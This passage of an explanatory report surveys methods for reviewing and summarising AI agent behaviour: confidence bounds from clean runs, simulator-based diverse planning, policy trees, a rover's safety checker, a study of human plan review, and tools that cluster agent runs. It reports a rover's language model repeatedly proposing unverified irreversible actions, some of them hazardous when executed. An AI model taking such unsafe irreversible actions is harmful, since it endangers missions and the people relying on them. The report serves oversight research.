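| Everyone tries every method, 4 questions per method | 62.5% vs 75% correct | 38 in total |
| Separate groups, one planted branch | 50% vs 80% detect it | 36 per group |

The third design needs so few people because it compares each person with themselves, which cancels out differences in ability. The figure of 38 is a best case because it assumes that someone who does well on one plan does equally well on the others.

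Detection can't benefit from this, because each person meets the planted branch only once. Three methods and two versions of the last plan make six groups of 36, or 216 people, which would also be enough to detect a difference in accuracy of about five points. The researchers should name one main comparison in advance, preferably clustering against random choice, because nobody has made that comparison for contingent plans.

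A shipyard that only wants to check its own summary can test it with fewer people. It can plant a dangerous branch in a practice plan, produce the summary in the usual way and count how many reviewers miss the danger. If all 30 reviewers find it, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10%, by the same calculation used for rare events in simulated runs. If five of the first ten miss it, the shipyard can stop the test and change the summary.

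## Summarising agents that have no complete written plan

Many agents have no written plan for a program to cluster or search. A language model that controls a robot usually chooses each step as it goes, and a policy learned by trial and error may be a neural network that nobody can read. The only traces come from running the agent, usually in a simulator or a test copy of the real system. The results can also vary by chance. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *InconLens* that the same language-model agent can complete a task in one run and fail in the next with identical input.

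A program can still measure distances between these runs, pick medoids and apply must-show rules. But nobody knows how many different traces are possible, so the summary can only describe the runs that took place.

### What clean runs can rule out

An engineer can also learn from what doesn't happen. Suppose the agent runs n times and a program finds no power cut in any of the runs. The earlier formula for the chance of missing a rare trace, solved for the probability p, gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

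p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above 3/n, n clean runs would happen less than 5% of the time, so the engineer can be 95% confident that the rate is lower.

| Clean runs | Exact limit on the rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 58 | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

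After 300 clean runs, a robot that makes 250 journeys a year might still cut the power two or three times a year.

The lunar rover that Huang and colleagues tested performed no hazardous action in 58 runs of a full physics simulation. That puts the rate below about 5% for their mix of missions. But 14 of the 16 missions ran only three times each, and three runs without a hazardous action rule out only rates above 63% for that mission. Their 21,000 faster trials put the rate below about 1 in 7,000. Those trials used a search program in place of the language model and a simplified world in place of the physics simulation, so that figure doesn't apply to the complete system.

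The bound holds only if the test conditions match real use. If the simulated site never has a live cable, 300 runs without a power cut are no evidence about sites that do. The runs also have to be independent. Suppose one site in ten has a live cable, and the engineer runs the agent 60 times on each of five simulated sites. There is a 59% chance that none of the five has a live cable, however often the agent runs on them. For any behaviour that depends on the site, n is therefore 5, not 300.

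A small change in the software can invalidate a test. Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. When they restarted one model with a slightly different launch command, its share of valid plans fell from 88% to 18%, although the weights, prompts and screenshots were the same. The new command had made the server recompile some of its low-level code.

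The limit rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n) if the program recognises only 80% of power cuts, and to about 6/n if the engineer wants 95% confidence about 20 behaviours at once.

### Searching a simulator for varied behaviour

A search program can use the simulator to look for unusual behaviour instead of waiting for it to turn up.

*Monte Carlo tree search* builds a tree by running many simulations. Each node records the average result of the simulations that passed through it, and the search returns more often to the promising nodes. *Diverse, Top-k, and Top-Quality Planning Over Simulators* describes how to extract a set of plans from the finished tree. At each step of a plan, the program divides the value of the chosen action by the value of the best available one. The plan's score is the product of these ratios, so a plan that always takes the best action scores 1. A plan that does so at every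 step but one, where it takes an action worth 0.6 when the best is worth 0.8, scores 0.75. The program goes through the plans in order of score and keeps each one that is different enough from those already kept.

The researchers tested this on drones that carry medical supplies across a battlefield where the enemy's positions are unknown. A set of up to five plans succeeded if at least one drone arrived. In the diverse sets, at least half of the states in each new plan had to be absent from every earlier plan. At medium to high risk, these sets succeeded 1.8 to 3.7 times as often as a single plan. Some of that gain comes from sending more drones, but the diverse sets also did significantly better than sets of the five best plans. Extracting a set took about two thousandths of a second once the tree was built.

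The search tree limits how varied the plans can be, because the search spends most of its time near the best plan and may hardly explore the rest of the tree. The researchers also warn that two plans can have few states and actions in common and still be essentially the same.

Abdelwahed, Toniolo and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic*, address the second problem by letting an expert name the features that matter, as in the behaviour space described earlier. They write each feature in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about the order of events. For the construction robot, one formula could be "the power stays on until the robot has radioed the crew". The program searches breadth-first, uses the simulator to find the result of each action, and abandons any path whose combination of features it has already found. To keep the search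 manageable, it also abandons states that contain nothing new.

They compared this planner with a simpler version that collects plans without looking for new behaviours. The test set had 1,358 problems, including levels of the puzzle game Puzznic and simulated attacks on computer networks. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem.

| Plans requested | Problems solved: full / simple | Behaviours per problem both solved: full / simple | Average minutes: full / simple |
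|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 193 / 222 | 2.0 / 1.7 | 2.9 / 1.2 |
| 10 | 78 / 179 | 7.4 / 2.7 | 8.2 / 0.4 |
| 100 | 33 / 97 | 9.9 / 4.6 | 12.4 / 0.5 |

The gain in variety is large, but the full planner solved fewer than half as many problems when asked for ten plans. The comparison of behaviours covers only problems that both planners solved, which are probably the easier ones. The benefit also varied between problem sets; with ten plans requested, the full planner found 24 behaviours against 4 on three Puzznic levels, but only 9 against 6 on six networks. Because the search abandons so many states, its failure to find a behaviour doesn't prove the behaviour is impossible.

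Both methods have a more basic limitation for a reviewer. They find things that some agent could do in the simulated world, but a particular learned policy might never do any of them. To review that policy, an engineer could keep it fixed and use the search to select what it encounters, such as rocks, rubble and live cables. The named features would then describe how the policy responds.

### Agents that write part of a plan

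Some language-model agents do write down branches before they act. Dong and colleagues studied prompts that appear on a screen for less than a second, often too briefly for a model to read them and respond. While the screen is idle, their agent's model writes a small *policy tree* in which each branch has a condition, an action and a deadline. For a prompt that may ask for one of three keys, the tree has a root and three branches, such as "if the prompt requests F12, press F12".

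When the screen changes, the model only has to choose a branch or output "none". A separate program then checks that the branch is currently allowed, that the model assigned it enough confidence when writing the tree, that the deadline hasn't passed, and that the action is on an approved list. If any check fails or no branch matches, the agent takes no action and replans.

When prompts lasted 650 milliseconds, this agent pressed the right key in 33 of 42 trials (79%), compared with 21 (50%) for the same model without a prepared tree. Neither pressed a wrong key. On 39 tasks from an outside benchmark, the two were about equal, with 6 successes for the agent with a tree and 7 for the one without. The tree helped when the model could list the possible responses in advance, but the agent without a tree did better when the model couldn't.

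A person could read such a tree in a few seconds, but that is too slow. The model takes about two seconds to write it, and the agent may use it moments later. What someone can approve beforehand is the list of permitted actions and the rule that the agent does nothing when no branch matches. They can also read a sample of old trees, and the experiments show what to look for:

- **Vague conditions.** When there were five possible keys but the model could write only one or two branches, it wrote conditions like "prompt visible", which match every prompt. The agent pressed a wrong key in 13 of 42 trials with one branch and 12 of 42 with two.
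- **Catch-all branches that act.** When the model could write seven branches for five keys, it filled the extra places with branches like "unknown prompt" and gave them a default key. The agent pressed a wrong key in 15 of 42 trials. With a limit of five, it pressed none.
- **Missing outcomes.** With five keys of unequal probability and room for four, 39 of 42 trees left out exactly the rarest one. The agent should then do nothing if that key comes up, which is safe only where doing nothing is safe.

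Reading a tree doesn't reveal every fault. In the last of these tests, the agent failed all 42 trials, including those with common keys, even though its branches were sound. The model had entered each key's probability, at most 35%, in the field for its confidence in the branch, and the program blocked every branch with confidence below 45%. Another model wrote mostly valid trees but then chose the right branch only 39% of the time. In the robot's contingent plan, the observation determines the branch, but here the model may misread the observation.

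In Huang and colleagues' rover, a language model proposes a sequence of steps, a program called Thoth executes up to 16 of them, and the model plans again from the result. The rover never writes a branched plan, and no plan exists for long enough to review, so the researchers let a person inspect the rover's rules before the mission: which actions count as irreversible, what each one requires, which sensor measurements count as evidence, and which actions need permission from Earth.

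These rules were needed because the model proposed an irreversible action with an unverified requirement 19 times in normal operation across the 58 runs. The researchers inserted four more such proposals, and Thoth withheld all 23. The rover carried out all 21 such proposals under a rule that let it act on assumptions, and eight were hazardous. If Thoth finds that an irreversible action can't be safe for the rest of the mission, it stops and names the action, so the ground crew has a specific problem to solve.

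The proof that the rules work applies to any planner, however bad, but assumes the sensors are right. In the simulated rover, 0.7% of sensor values were wrong. The faster trials produced no hazardous actions at error rates up to 2%, but two in 1,000 at 5% and four in 1,000 at 10%.

The proof also depends on the list of irreversible actions. Picking up an object and putting it down count as reversible, but the rover dropped objects 10 times in 196 attempts, and it can't pick anything up from the ground. Five runs ended because of this. A reviewer who saw one of those traces might ask for stricter checks before the rover moves a spare part that can't be replaced.

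### What people notice when they review a plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether letting people read and edit an agent's plan is a useful safeguard. The study had 248 participants and six everyday tasks, including currency trades, a credit card payment and a trip to Japan. A language model wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action during execution, some could do both, and some could do neither.

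The plans were numbered lists of steps with no branches. Experts rated three of the six original plans as fully correct and found faults in the others. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. The researchers counted this trust as calibrated if participants trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a faulty one.

| | Neither | Approve actions | Edit plan | Both |
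|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan quality (1–5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Calibrated trust in the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Participants would score 50% if they trusted every plan, and they nearly did. Those who couldn't edit the plans trusted the three faulty ones 87% of the time, the same rate as for the three correct ones.

However, the experts' ratings did not always predict the outcome. The faulty plan for the card payment led to the right result in about three quarters of cases without any editing. The currency task is a clearer test. It required two trades, but the plan put both in one step, and the agent could perform only one action per step. The task never succeeded for participants who could not edit the plan, yet more than 80% of them trusted it. Those who could edit it had to split the step in two, and only 10% to 13% of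 them got the right result.

Editing improved this plan slightly on average but made the three correct plans worse. The overall differences in completed tasks were not significant. People who could intervene were less confident, and intervening at both stages took more mental effort.

For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary while carrying it out. When execution was automatic, 3% to 6% of participants got the right result, compared with 22% to 23% of those who approved each action. A trace of one failed run would have shown this fault, which nobody could have found by reading the plan.

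The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, so its success rates are a poor guide to current agents. People's tendency to trust a tidy, plausible plan is more likely to persist. The experiment did not test how well people review branches, since no participant had to ask what the agent would do if, for example, the payment failed.

### Grouping many runs for a reader

Developers who run one agent hundreds of times have the same problem as the site manager, and several groups built tools for them in 2026. Yan and colleagues interviewed five developers over six months about comparing repeated runs. The developers wanted to see first which runs had succeeded, then where the runs diverged, and finally the original logs. One asked to see abnormal or rare execution paths.

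Their tool lines up runs by *information nodes*, points at which the agent has learned enough to move on. "Extracted the database schema" is one, whichever commands the agent used. For the construction robot, "knows whether the cable is live" could be another. This avoids a weakness of edit distance, which treats two ways of finding out the same thing as different. The researchers tested the tool with a case study and expert interviews.

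Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, groups single steps instead. A program converts the text of each step into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then clusters these lists. A language model names each cluster from a few examples. Each run becomes a short sequence of cluster names, and the distances for contingent plans can be used to compare these sequences. The method needs little enough computation to cover millions of steps, whereas tools that use a language model to read each run can often cover only a sample. Dar acknowledges that long passages of code can distort the clusters and that old clusters may fit new behaviour badly. Once developers understand a fault, they can write a check that looks for it in every later run, much like a must-show rule.

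The tool *AgentSpy* (2026) compares runs by what the agent accessed, such as files and network hosts. Each difference between two runs is therefore specific, like a file that the agent read in only one of them. This would suit a reviewer who worries about private data, since the tool works from a log of the agent's actions and needs no language model to interpret them.

These tools can greatly shorten the material. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) turned 3,973 runs of programming agents into graphs. In the collection with the longest logs, the logs averaged 144,587 lines per run and the graphs averaged 46 nodes. Repeated actions share a node, which makes it easy to see loops where the agent keeps trying the same thing.

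Repeated runs also provide an estimate of how often each kind of behaviour occurs, which a contingent plan does not. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) describes an agent that decides whether to grant access to a system. Its answers formed one cluster of 58, another of 37 and three of one answer each. The largest cluster therefore accounts for about 59% of answers, give or take 10 percentage points.

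The analysis treated the three answers that occurred only once as negligible. A reviewer should read them first, because a rare and dangerous behaviour would probably appear only once. They also help estimate how much the sample has missed. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new is the share of observations that are the only one of their kind. Here that is 3 in 98, or about 3%. For the search-and-rescue team whose 100 runs all produced different diagrams, it is 100%, so groups based on identical diagrams are too narrow to help predict the next run.

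Groups can also show how successful runs differ from failed ones. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) compared 16 runs in which a programming agent fixed a fault with 16 in which it didn't. The agent's reflection on its own work made up 9.5% of the labelled behaviour in the last three turns of the failed runs and 2.8% in the successful ones, a difference of 6.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.2). In four failed runs and one successful run, the agent recognised that it lacked some knowledge and then submitted its work. This pattern is useful to look for, but with so few runs the difference could easily be chance.

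There is less evidence about what readers learn. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a controlled study in which people answered ten multiple-choice questions about programming agents, each based on one trace. The researchers concluded that people understood a trace and found errors more effectively and quickly with a visual version than with the original log. But someone had already chosen the traces, so the study doesn't test whether a few runs can represent hundreds.

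The test proposed for contingent plans would need one change to measure this. Participants should estimate how often the agent will take each action, because an agent that behaves differently each time has no single correct next action. Researchers could then compare those estimates with runs that were not used to make the summary.
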